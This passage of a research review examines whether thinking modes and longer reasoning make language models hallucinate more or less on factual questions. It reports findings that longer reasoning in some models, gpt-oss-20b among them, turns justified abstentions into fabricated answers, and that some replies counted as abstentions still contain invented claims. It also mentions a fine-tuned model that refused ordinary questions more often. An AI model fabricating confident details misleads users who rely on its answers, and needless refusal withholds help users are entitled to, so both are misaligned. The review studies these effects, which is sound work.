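Gekhman and colleagues then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra tokens help regardless of their content. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the intermediate results of earlier ones, so a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy on a single attempt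 rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real traces the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler recovered most of the gain on one attempt. At larger values of *k*, it fell clearly short of real thinking.

To test whether the model performs better in thinking mode simply because its developer trained that mode more, the researchers ran a version in which the filler sentence appears only once. It did worse than the full-length filler, which suggests that the additional computation is a cause. Performance on SimpleQA Verified improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. In one example, the question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model wrongly answered 2019. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018,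 although the trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search that the model could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

The other explanation, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They had a language model extract the facts mentioned in each trace and remove any that restated the question or directly linked it to the correct answer or to the answer the model gave. Then they gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as ordinary context with thinking off or in place of the trace with thinking on. In both conditions the model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, it did as well with the facts in place of the trace as with full thinking, using far fewer tokens.

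Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, its trace listed the kings in order, and when the researchers supplied that list without the line about the tenth, the model correctly named Birendra. Given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The averages over 2,000 questions are better evidence than this example, because a list of the first nine kings rules out nine wrong answers, which is closer to working out the answer than to remembering it.

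The model generates the facts in the list itself, and they may be false. Gekhman and colleagues audited the traces and found that those containing a false fact led to a correct answer less often.

### Facts that the model has stored

Both mechanisms only help a model recall facts already stored in its weights, which suggests that thinking should not help when the fact is missing. Calderon and colleagues test this most directly, because they first established whether a model had a fact stored and then measured the effect of thinking.

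Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, each with and without thinking, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and sampled every question eight times. They always kept thinking off when measuring whether a model had stored a fact, so that it could not pass by working the answer out. They work at Google Research and report results for four Gemini models in both modes, so their evidence on the effect of thinking comes partly from a developer testing its own models.

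The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking and about 11–12% with it. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model had not stored (one passage of the paper gives 5–15%).

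The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking improved recall of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the most-visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reverse the order in which the source text mentions two things, and 12 on questions that keep it. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made the models built for it more consistently correct, rather than merely making their answers more varied and so more likely to include a right one.

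When the model recovered the few facts classed as not stored, it may have inferred them from other facts or made an educated guess, or the test for storage may have missed them. Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on such answers may promote hallucination. The category is also small for the strongest models, at 2–5% of 2,150 facts, or about 40 to 110.

When a question is about a made-up person or bookstore, the model has no stored facts about it to recall, so reasoning cannot provide the benefit that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Factual priming could even do harm. If someone asks about an invented Hong Kong bookstore, the model might recall true facts about real Hong Kong bookstores while reasoning, and these would make a plausible street name or opening year easier to produce. Neither team tested this, because all their questions were about real things.

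Thinking could still help with unknown entities, because a failed search is evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose that half of the facts a model can't recall directly are stored, and that thinking recovers half of the stored ones and a tenth of the others. Out of 100 such facts, it recovers 25 that are stored and 5 that are not, leaving 70, of which 25 are stored. A failed search therefore lowers the chance that the model has stored the fact from 50% to 36%, which is a good reason to abstain. Models may not use this evidence, even if thinking improves their recall. Qwen3-8B's move towards abstention on SimpleQA would be consistent with using it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's move towards answering would not.

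Calderon and colleagues' data can't show whether thinking makes models fabricate more about things they do not know, because their prompts asked only for short answers. Fewer than 5% of responses were abstentions or answers at the wrong level of detail, and the scoring excluded them. Nearly all the failures that remained after thinking must therefore have been wrong answers.

### Correct answers that thinking overturned

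Calderon and colleagues sort facts into those a model recalls directly, those it recalls only with thinking and those it fails to recall. They have no category for facts the model gets right directly but wrong after thinking, and pass@k does not measure such losses either. Wang and colleagues looked for these losses by testing five sizes of Qwen3 on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, as shares of all questions. The other columns give the fraction of wrong direct answers that thinking corrected and the fraction of correct ones that it overturned.

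| Qwen3 model | Wrong → correct | Correct → wrong | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 16% | 22% |
| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 20% | 15% |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 25% | 14% |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 26% | 11% |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 26% | 10% |

Thinking raised accuracy at every model size. The 32B model's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.1%, almost exactly as Yao and colleagues found for the same model. As the table shows, thinking corrected about ten of its answers in every hundred questions and turned about six correct answers into wrong ones. With thinking on, the smallest model gave wrong answers to more than a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly with thinking off.

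With thinking off, a Qwen3 model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues report that the reasoning traces for such reversals often contain phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They take this as a sign that the model had stored the fact and that thinking disrupted its recall, an effect they call thinking-induced hallucination.

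The measurement doesn't fully justify that name. The grader, Qwen3-32B, marked each response only as correct or incorrect, so a model that first said "Australia" and then said it wasn't sure would count as having hallucinated. The figures probably also include chance variation. These models sample their answers, so a question that a model gets right half the time will go from correct to wrong in a quarter of all pairs of runs, even if both runs use the same mode. The 5–8% of questions in the third column is therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage than an estimate of it, and the same is true of the figures for corrections. Chance adds equally to both columns on average, so the net gain is more reliable than either figure alone.

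The gain also shrinks on harder questions. Wang and colleagues tested the 4B and 8B models on six sets of factual questions, and thinking improved both models' accuracy on every set. On SimpleQA, though, the 4B model improved only from 3.7% to 4.0% and the 8B model from 4.2% to 5.0%. This agrees with the storage results of Calderon and colleagues, since small models have stored few of the facts SimpleQA tests.

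### Thinking about material in the prompt

Two further studies tested whether thinking makes a model more accurate about a text or situation given in the prompt. They provide less evidence about parametric knowledge but more about when a model responds that it can't tell.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) asks models about environments such as small grid-based games, chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal. A program stores the full true state of each environment, and every false claim a model makes about it counts as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for two Claude 4.6 models. The chess rates are from the version whose prompt showed the board without a second, coded description of the position.

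| Test | Sonnet 4.6, off → on | Opus 4.6, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Grid games, overall | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% |
| Grid games, reading what is visible | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Grid games, predicting what an action causes | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Grid games, recognising missing information | 1.1% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| Chess, overall | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% |

Thinking helped a lot in chess but slightly hurt in the grid games, where it improved the reading of visible facts but worsened predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. Part of the gain in chess probably comes from the set-up, because a model with thinking off had 256 tokens for its whole reply, which leaves little room to work through a long sequence of moves.

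The terminal records are the closest to a test of abstention, because for one group of questions the evidence does not support a definite answer. Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated on 41.3% of these with thinking off and 36.5% with thinking at the medium level. GPT-5.5 went from 19.2% with no reasoning to 23.1% at medium effort. Each change is only four or five questions out of about a hundred, so neither shows much. GPT-5.5 did improve by a wide margin on the other questions about the same records.

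In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that do not exist, half in English and half in Chinese, and had models judge each one as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, thinking lowered the share of "uncertain" verdicts and raised the detection score, which the researchers call recall. They conclude that reasoning makes the models more confident and more willing to give a definite judgement.

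Here, greater confidence was mostly justified, because a definite "hallucinated" is the right verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro called 93.2% of the English descriptions uncertain and still scored 53.4%, so an uncertain verdict must earn partial credit. The scores are consistent with half a point, which is what Qiu and colleagues give it in their accuracy measure. With half credit, the score would have stayed the same if thinking had turned equal numbers of uncertain verdicts into right and wrong ones. It rose, so more of them became right than wrong.

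This task still differs from answering a question about an invented name, because the model looks for errors in a finished text and does not have to supply any details. The set also contains no real entities, so a model that calls everything hallucinated would get a perfect score. Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% on the English descriptions. On English passages about real subjects, some accurate and some with errors inserted, its accuracy was 53.8%. Answering "uncertain" every time would have scored 50%.

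## Longer thinking in the same model, and the theoretical limit on what it adds

Turning on thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA and cut its wrong answers by about 40%. To test whether more thinking would help further, Zhao and colleagues kept thinking on and had GPT-5 write about ten times as many reasoning tokens. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its hallucination ratio rose by about nine percentage points, which almost cancelled the earlier reduction.

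GPT-5 is one of 14 reasoning models in the study. The team first posted it in September 2025 with 12 models and two benchmarks, and the current version has 14 and three. All the main tests are closed-book, meaning that the models answer from parametric knowledge alone. The team again used 800 SimpleQA questions and all of FRAMES, and added 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, a set that reads like search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"). These were the settings for each way of lengthening the thinking:

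| Method | Models | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b | low, medium, high |
| | Grok-3 mini | low, high |
| Token budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens |
| Appending "Wait" | five Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models | 0, 2, 4, 8 or 12 times |

Each model answered the same questions at each of its settings. Sorting responses by length instead could link long traces to wrong answers even if length did no harm, because a model may write more when a question confuses it. The questions were also ordinary, whereas *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* shows that accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer on tasks designed to produce that result, such as counting problems with distracting details.

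The three methods may change more than the length, though. Training a model to respond to effort levels could teach it not only to write more but also to keep going until it has an answer. Claude was again instructed to use its whole token budget, in wording taken from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. The "Wait" models ran with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written and may distort a trace that goes over the same few names many times.

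### Flat accuracy and more wrong answers

On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by about 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. It rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5, and fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini. If we treat two runs over 800 questions as independent samples, the standard error of a difference is at most 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the four increases but might explain the decrease.

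Accuracy did not consistently improve in most of the models, and the F-score followed a similar pattern. GPT-5's F-score stayed around 52% on SimpleQA at every effort level. On FRAMES, where questions have several steps and thinking should help more, gpt-oss-20b gained 5.7% between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, which used three times as many tokens. For the models that received extra "Wait"s, the F-score fluctuated without a trend.

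A model's behaviour can change while its F-score stays flat. At low effort, GPT-5 answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly. At high effort, wrong answers rose by nine points while the F-score stayed near 52%, so correct answers must have risen by between one and three points. Roughly one in five of the extra answers was therefore right, compared with about three in four of the answers GPT-5 gave at low effort. Under a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, high effort would do better only if that penalty were less than about a quarter of the credit for a correct answer.

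The two Gemini models were the main exception. Their F-scores rose by over 5% on SimpleQA and FRAMES as the budget grew, mostly because accuracy improved. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the smallest budget, which often cut the reasoning short. Their example is a FRAMES question about who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated only the new birth year before answering Harold Macmillan. With 512, it finished the calculation and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Of the errors that the larger budget removed on FRAMES, 71.5% became correct answers. Because this gain comes from letting a model complete a short calculation, it is little evidence of what more thinking does once the model has room to finish.

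The team repeated the experiment on SimpleQA Verified and again found more wrong answers with longer thinking in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also repeated it on SimpleQA with a prompt that did not tell the models to abstain when unsure. Accuracy again did not improve consistently with longer thinking. Hallucination ratios were now very high at every thinking length, above 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and longer thinking did not steadily lower them for any model.

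The filler experiment by Gekhman and colleagues gives some evidence about the effect of length alone. Pass@*k* fell beyond about 2,000 tokens and kept falling at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Guesses and invented details can't explain the decline, because filler contains neither. Pass@*k* doesn't distinguish errors from abstentions, so the lost answers could have become either.

### Where the new errors came from

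To see why the hallucination ratio changed, Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong at only one of two thinking lengths and checked what it had done at the other. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions that the model had declined at low effort. The other 5% were on questions that it had answered correctly at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high effort, and it abstained on 93.1% of the questions that it had got wrong only at low effort.

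In both models, then, the length of thinking mainly changed how often the models answered. Thinking longer seldom made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. GPT-5 mini's results on the 39 FlagEval questions fit this pattern, since most of the answers it added at high effort were wrong.

Some hallucination ratios were low at short lengths largely because the model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the amount of a bail bond set in Florida in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, it ran out before settling on a figure and replied that it did not know. With 512 tokens, it answered $2,000,000, but the bond was $3,000. An abstention caused by a cut-off trace looks the same in the table as one caused by doubt, but it is not evidence of whether the model could recognise a gap in its knowledge.

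Judging by the published examples, that complication does not apply to the effort levels of the OpenAI models. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b finished its reasoning, stated that it was uncertain and declined to answer. The rise in its answer rate is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that longer thinking can turn a justified "I don't know" into a fabricated answer. However, the evidence comes from only a few models, Grok-3 mini showed the opposite trend, and Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of these shifts to future work. They ran their tests between June 2025 and March 2026 on models released no later than August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

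### Majority voting over several attempts

A model can use extra computation to answer the same question several times rather than to write one long trace. In a method called self-consistency, the most common answer is chosen as the final one. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 1, 5, 10 and 15 short attempts.

Accuracy again barely improved. With 15 attempts, o3-mini used more than 15 times as many reasoning tokens without answering more questions correctly. GPT-5 mini gained about one point on SimpleQA by the fifth attempt and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, about four points. But voting lowered the hallucination ratio of every model tested, by eight points for GPT-5 mini and around five for o3-mini.

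The team then looked at the questions that a model got wrong with one attempt but not with a vote of 15. The table shows what happened to these avoided errors, in percent.

| Model | SimpleQA: abstained | SimpleQA: correct | FACTS: abstained | FACTS: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9 | 26.1 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| o3-mini | 79.6 | 20.4 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
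| Qwen3-8B | 96.7 | 3.3 | 99.4 | 0.6 |

Most of the avoided errors became abstentions (nearly all of them for Qwen3-8B), except for Gemini on FACTS Parametric. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may do better on FACTS because it knows more, or because the questions resemble search queries, which Google's models may handle well.

A likely reason for the abstentions is that invented answers differ from one attempt to the next, while every "I don't know" counts as the same answer. Suppose a model that doesn't know a date abstains in 40% of its attempts and otherwise picks at random among six wrong dates. A single attempt is wrong 60% of the time. In 15 attempts, we expect six abstentions and one or two votes for each date, so the most common answer is usually an abstention.

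*Does Thinking More Always Help?* found a much larger benefit from voting. The study extended traces with prompts like "Wait" and found that performance first improved and then declined. With the same total budget, a majority vote over several independent traces reached up to 20% higher accuracy than one extended trace. The contrast with factual recall makes sense if separate attempts at a reasoning problem can each work out the right answer, which they cannot do for a birthday the model does not know.

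Voting can therefore help someone who wants fewer fabrications, at 15 times the cost. It also shows that a model's attempts, taken together, help indicate whether it knows the answer. GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio rose when it spent more effort on a single trace and fell when it spent more on separate attempts.

### More effort with a search tool

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer thinking fails in general or only when the information is missing. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions combine several hard-to-find clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, identified through an article about its allegorical theme whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. GPT-5 mini answered the 200 questions at different levels of reasoning effort, with and without a search tool.

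With the tool, more effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model also answered slightly more of the questions, 61.0% instead of 57.8%, so more abstention can't explain the improvement. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased hallucinations by over 10%.

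These figures are imprecise because the test had only 200 questions, but the gain in accuracy with search is still more than twice its standard error. A model that works for longer can also run more searches and read more documents, so some of the gain from effort comes from new information rather than from more thinking about the same evidence.

*Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* seems to contradict the other studies. It reports that smaller models answer complex factual questions more accurately when they reason for longer. But the method also uses distillation and a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts that brings in information the model may not have. The result is therefore compatible with flat accuracy in closed-book tests.

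Gekhman and colleagues sampled many traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and simulated two ways of keeping only the more promising ones, which shows roughly how much each might help. On SimpleQA Verified, average accuracy was 27.9% without filtering. Keeping only traces that recalled some fact raised it to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose recalled facts all passed a check by a model with web search raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the three figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. The first filter used nothing outside the model and still helped a little, presumably because some of the answers were already in the weights.

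### The theorem

Zhao and colleagues also prove that additional computation can improve recall only up to a limit. Their proof starts from what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Each question $c$ has $m$ possible answers, and the true answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of them, whatever the answers to other questions are. For example, knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help you guess a particular person's.

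The initial uncertainty about $A$ is $\log_2 m$ bits, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. The mutual information $I(A;X)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty. It is zero if $X$ is unrelated to $A$ and $\log_2 m$ if $X$ reveals $A$ completely.

The theorem covers any "compute-only" method, which sends a series of queries to a fixed, trained model $\hat p$ and derives a final output $\hat R$ from $T_k$, the transcript of queries and responses after $k$ rounds. Each query may depend on earlier outputs. One long reasoning trace fits this description, and so does a vote over 15 attempts. The method may also use the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers, but it cannot use anything outside the model.

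These definitions produce a chain in which each item depends on the true answer only through the item before it:

$$A \;\rightarrow\; \hat p \;\rightarrow\; T_k \;\rightarrow\; \hat R$$

The true answer $A$ can influence the model only through training. Once we fix the model, $A$ has no further influence on the transcript, because the method chooses each query from the question and the earlier outputs, and the model generates each response from its weights and the query. The method then derives its output from the transcript, perhaps with random choices independent of $A$.

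Information theory has a standard result about such chains, the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Applied to each link, it gives the theorem:

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;T_k\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

The right-hand side is the information about the answer that training left in the model. It does not depend on $k$, so adding rounds cannot raise this limit. Wang and colleagues make the same point informally, writing that longer thinking "does not create new evidence".

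With a search tool, the method can query an outside source $O$, so the transcript depends on both the model and the source. The ceiling becomes $I(A;(\hat p,O)\mid c)$, which can be much higher. More computation can then be worthwhile because it extracts more from the source, which fits the BrowseComp-Plus result.

To turn a ceiling on information into a floor on errors, Zhao and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a result from the early 1950s. Suppose that we have seen the output and want to know the true answer. We may be unsure whether the output is right, which accounts for at most one bit. If it is wrong, we also have to find out which of the other answers is right, which takes at most $\log_2 m$ bits. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the output is therefore at most $1 + P_e\log_2 m$ bits, where $P_e$ is the probability of error. It also equals $\log_2 m - I(A;\hat R\mid c)$,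 by the definition of mutual information. Let $I$ stand for the theorem's ceiling, the information about the answer that training left in the model. Combining the two expressions and applying the theorem then gives

$$P_e\ge 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}$$

An abstention counts as an error here, since it is not the true answer. The formula is a bound on accuracy.

### The bound for a birthday

A birthday has 365 possible values if we ignore leap years, which amounts to about 8.5 bits. If training left no information about it in the model, the bound is

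$$P_e\ge 1-\frac{0+1}{8.51}\approx 0.88$$

The model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. If it has half the information it needs, about 4.26 bits, the bound is

$$P_e\ge 1-\frac{4.26+1}{8.51}\approx 0.38$$

The bound depends heavily on the number of possible answers, as these calculations show:

| Possible answers | Lowest possible error, no information | Error of a blind guess | Lowest possible error, half the information |
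|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 (a month) | 72% | 92% | 22% |
| 100 (a year within a century) | 85% | 99% | 35% |
| 365 (a birthday) | 88% | 99.7% | 38% |
| 10,000 (one of many names) | 92% | 99.99% | 42% |

The columns for no information and for a blind guess should match, because a model without any information can do no better than guess. They differ because the formula allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the output is right, and there is hardly any such uncertainty when the output is almost certainly wrong. A sharper form of Fano's inequality uses the exact uncertainty instead of a full bit, and gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% for the birthday with no information and 39% with half. The simple formula's limit is therefore too low with no information but nearly exact with half. For yes-or-no questions, the simple formula gives no limit.

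Real questions rarely have equally likely answers. A model can often give the right nationality for a footballer with a typically Brazilian name without ever having learned anything about the player. Zhao and colleagues handle this by starting from the actual uncertainty about the answer instead of $\log_2 m$. When one answer is much more likely than the rest, that uncertainty is small and the limit is weaker. The limit is strictest for dates, numbers and rare names, which are also the details that make a fabrication look convincing.

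The bound is also an average over the possible outcomes of training and the answers the model could give by chance, so it cannot rule out a lucky guess about a single person.

### What the limit leaves open

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model has too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if the model has the information but fails to extract it. The theorem applies to both kinds, but in practice it only restricts information-limited questions, where more thinking can't raise accuracy above what guessing from the available information would give.

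Only experiments can show how many questions are information-limited. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the facts, but could recall 10–20% of the facts only by thinking. The theorem allows large gains on those facts. Even with thinking, though, the models failed to recall some stored facts. A flat accuracy curve could therefore mean that the model lacks the facts, or that it has stored them but longer thinking doesn't retrieve them. Nobody has measured $I(A;\hat p\mid c)$ for the questions in SimpleQA, so the plateau that Zhao and colleagues observed is consistent with their theorem but doesn't prove that the theorem explains it.

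Abstention is a separate matter. If a method may also answer "I don't know", the error floor turns into a floor on the hallucination ratio, with $I$ again standing for the information that training left in the model:

$$\text{hallucination ratio}\;\ge\;\text{answer rate}-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}$$

For a birthday about which the model has no information, the last term is about 12%. A model that always answers must therefore be wrong at least 88% of the time, and one that answers half the time must be wrong at least 38% of the time. A model that never answers may never be wrong. The theorem neither limits how far the answer rate can fall nor predicts whether longer thinking will raise or lower it. Zhao and colleagues say that the changes in answering behaviour are observations and do not follow from the theory.

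The theorem gives the same ceiling to two hypothetical models that differ in how many errors a user can avoid by letting them abstain. Both have, on average, half the information needed to answer questions about birthdays. The first has learned half of the birthdays perfectly and has no information about the others. The second has a best guess for everyone, which is right 61% of the time, but has no way to distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. If both must answer every question, the first is wrong about 50% of the time and the second 39%. If they may abstain, the first can decline the half it never learned and make no errors, while the second can reduce its errors only by giving up correct answers in the same proportion.

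The first model can do this only if it can distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it has not. That information is about the model, so it need not come from the world. The data-processing inequality still applies, but the limit is high because the weights determine whether a fact is stored. A long reasoning trace, or a comparison of several attempts, could in principle bring that information out. The voting results suggest that it is partly accessible, as does a plot that Kalai and colleagues reproduce from OpenAI, in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

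Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem of their own, that a pretrained model must make errors at a certain rate if its probabilities are well calibrated. They stress that this holds only for base models, so it does not prove that fabrication is unavoidable. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Neither theorem rules out a reasoning model recognising that it lacks a fact.

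Testing whether longer thinking makes a model recognise this more often requires questions where abstaining is the right response. SimpleQA is a poor test because every question has an answer, which a model that declines may have been able to recall. On unanswerable questions, *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that switching thinking on lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points across 13 models that had no documents to consult.

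## Questions about names that do not exist

A wrong answer on SimpleQA may come from a fact the model never learned or one it failed to retrieve. When a question uses an invented name, the model has nothing to retrieve, so any detail it supplies is a fabrication. The grader also doesn't need an answer key, since it only has to decide whether the reply treats the named thing as real.

Choosing a name for these questions is difficult because it must be both unused and plausible. If anyone has used it before, the model's training data may include information about it. If it doesn't look like a real name of its kind, the model can reject it for that reason alone, which would reveal little about how it handles a real but obscure name.

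### Making up the names

Bang and colleagues included such a test in HalluLens in 2025. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they swapped words between real names, which produced species such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and discarded any result that appeared in their reference databases. For businesses, events and products, they used language models to invent names. Models often identify names they invented as fictional, so two models proposed names, a third combined them, and the three rotated through these roles. The researchers then searched the web and removed names that existed.

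The test covered 13 models, none of them a reasoning model, and measured how often each treated a made-up name as real. Averaged over the two parts of the test, Llama-3.1-405B did so for 7% of the names and Mistral 7B for 86%. Every model accepted the recombined species and medicines more often than the invented businesses, events and products (66% and 19% for GPT-4o). Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are the same size and from the same developer, scored 24% and 41%. A gap of 17 points can therefore arise without any reasoning training, so a similar gap between a reasoning model and an unrelated model would be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

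*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) is a much larger test, with 62,411 names generated from 17 collections of real names. About 37,000 are terms from medicine, science and law, and the rest are entities such as festivals, conferences, elections, accidents and creative works.

To make up a term, their program first blends words. It cuts two real words where a common prefix or suffix ends and joins the front of one to the back of the other, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make up an entity's name, it counts the two- and three-word sequences in real names of one type. It uses frequent sequences, such as "Methods in" and "Battle for", as templates and fills them with rarer words, producing the conference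 "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the historical event "Battle for Wagner".

The program then searches for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and drops any name that occurs there. Dolma ends in 2023, so a name coined later could remain on the list. A phrase can also be absent from Dolma and still make sense, as with "levamisole dermatitis", which stayed on the list. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase as a rash caused by the drug, but without a caveat its answer would count as a hallucination.

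Jung and Gonen also asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. Invented entities scored 2.64 for specificity, significantly lower than the 3.62 for rare real ones. The differences for terms, and for the plausibility of entities, were not significant. But the comparison used only ten real terms and twelve real entities, and the two raters hardly agreed on the plausibility of terms, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Every model saw the same names, so such differences don't favour one model over another, but they do make the rates a less reliable guide to how models respond to real people or events they have never learned about.

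### Asking whether it exists, or assuming that it does

Some questions ask directly whether the thing exists ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?"). Others assume it exists and ask what it means, when it first appeared or where it took place. None includes an instruction for the model to abstain when unsure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether each reply abstained. Its instructions count many kinds of reply as abstaining, including admitting ignorance, pointing out the problem, asking for context and answering a corrected version of the question. On 120 replies that four people had also marked, it passed a statistical test of whether it could replace any one of them. Jung and Gonen report the share of replies that did not abstain, which for invented names is both the answer rate and the hallucination ratio. The table gives these percentages for the six models they ran on the full set, with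 the 17 collections weighted equally. The last column gives averages calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
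| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

The models accepted 16.2% of the names as real when asked whether the names existed, and explained 33.4% as if they were real when asked for a meaning. Excluding Gemma 3 lowers these figures to 10.2% and 22.8%, but the second is still roughly double the first.

Jung and Gonen conclude that models fabricate more readily once the user presupposes that the thing exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 confirmed the existence of 10% of the names but gave a date for only 1.4%. They suggest that questions about date and place allow only a narrow range of answers, whereas many things could pass as a meaning. Consistent with this, in a sample they tested, questions about a term's etymology, applications and relation to other concepts also produced more fabrication than those about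 date and place.

The low rates are hard to interpret because a model that declined every question would score 0%, and the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones. UnknownBench, an older test, addresses this by pairing questions about invented concepts with questions about real ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, used UnknownBench to compare several fine-tuned models. The model that caught the most unanswerable questions also refused most often on an ordinary factuality test.

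An abstention can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found specific claims about related things in 23 of them. Of those 23, 11 contained something false or non-existent when checked against the web. For instance, when asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be on record and then described a 2017 train derailment in Atlanta that supposedly grounded a Delta plane. The hallucination ratio therefore understates how much these models invent.

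### Reasoning models on PhantomBench

A model can use its reasoning trace to consider whether a thing exists before answering a question that assumes it does. If reasoning models did this, their rates on the other three questions should fall towards their rate on the existence question.

Jung and Gonen tested two reasoning models on samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and gpt-oss-20b, run at low, medium and high effort. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not abstain. For the two reasoning models, it covers only replies that reached a final answer.

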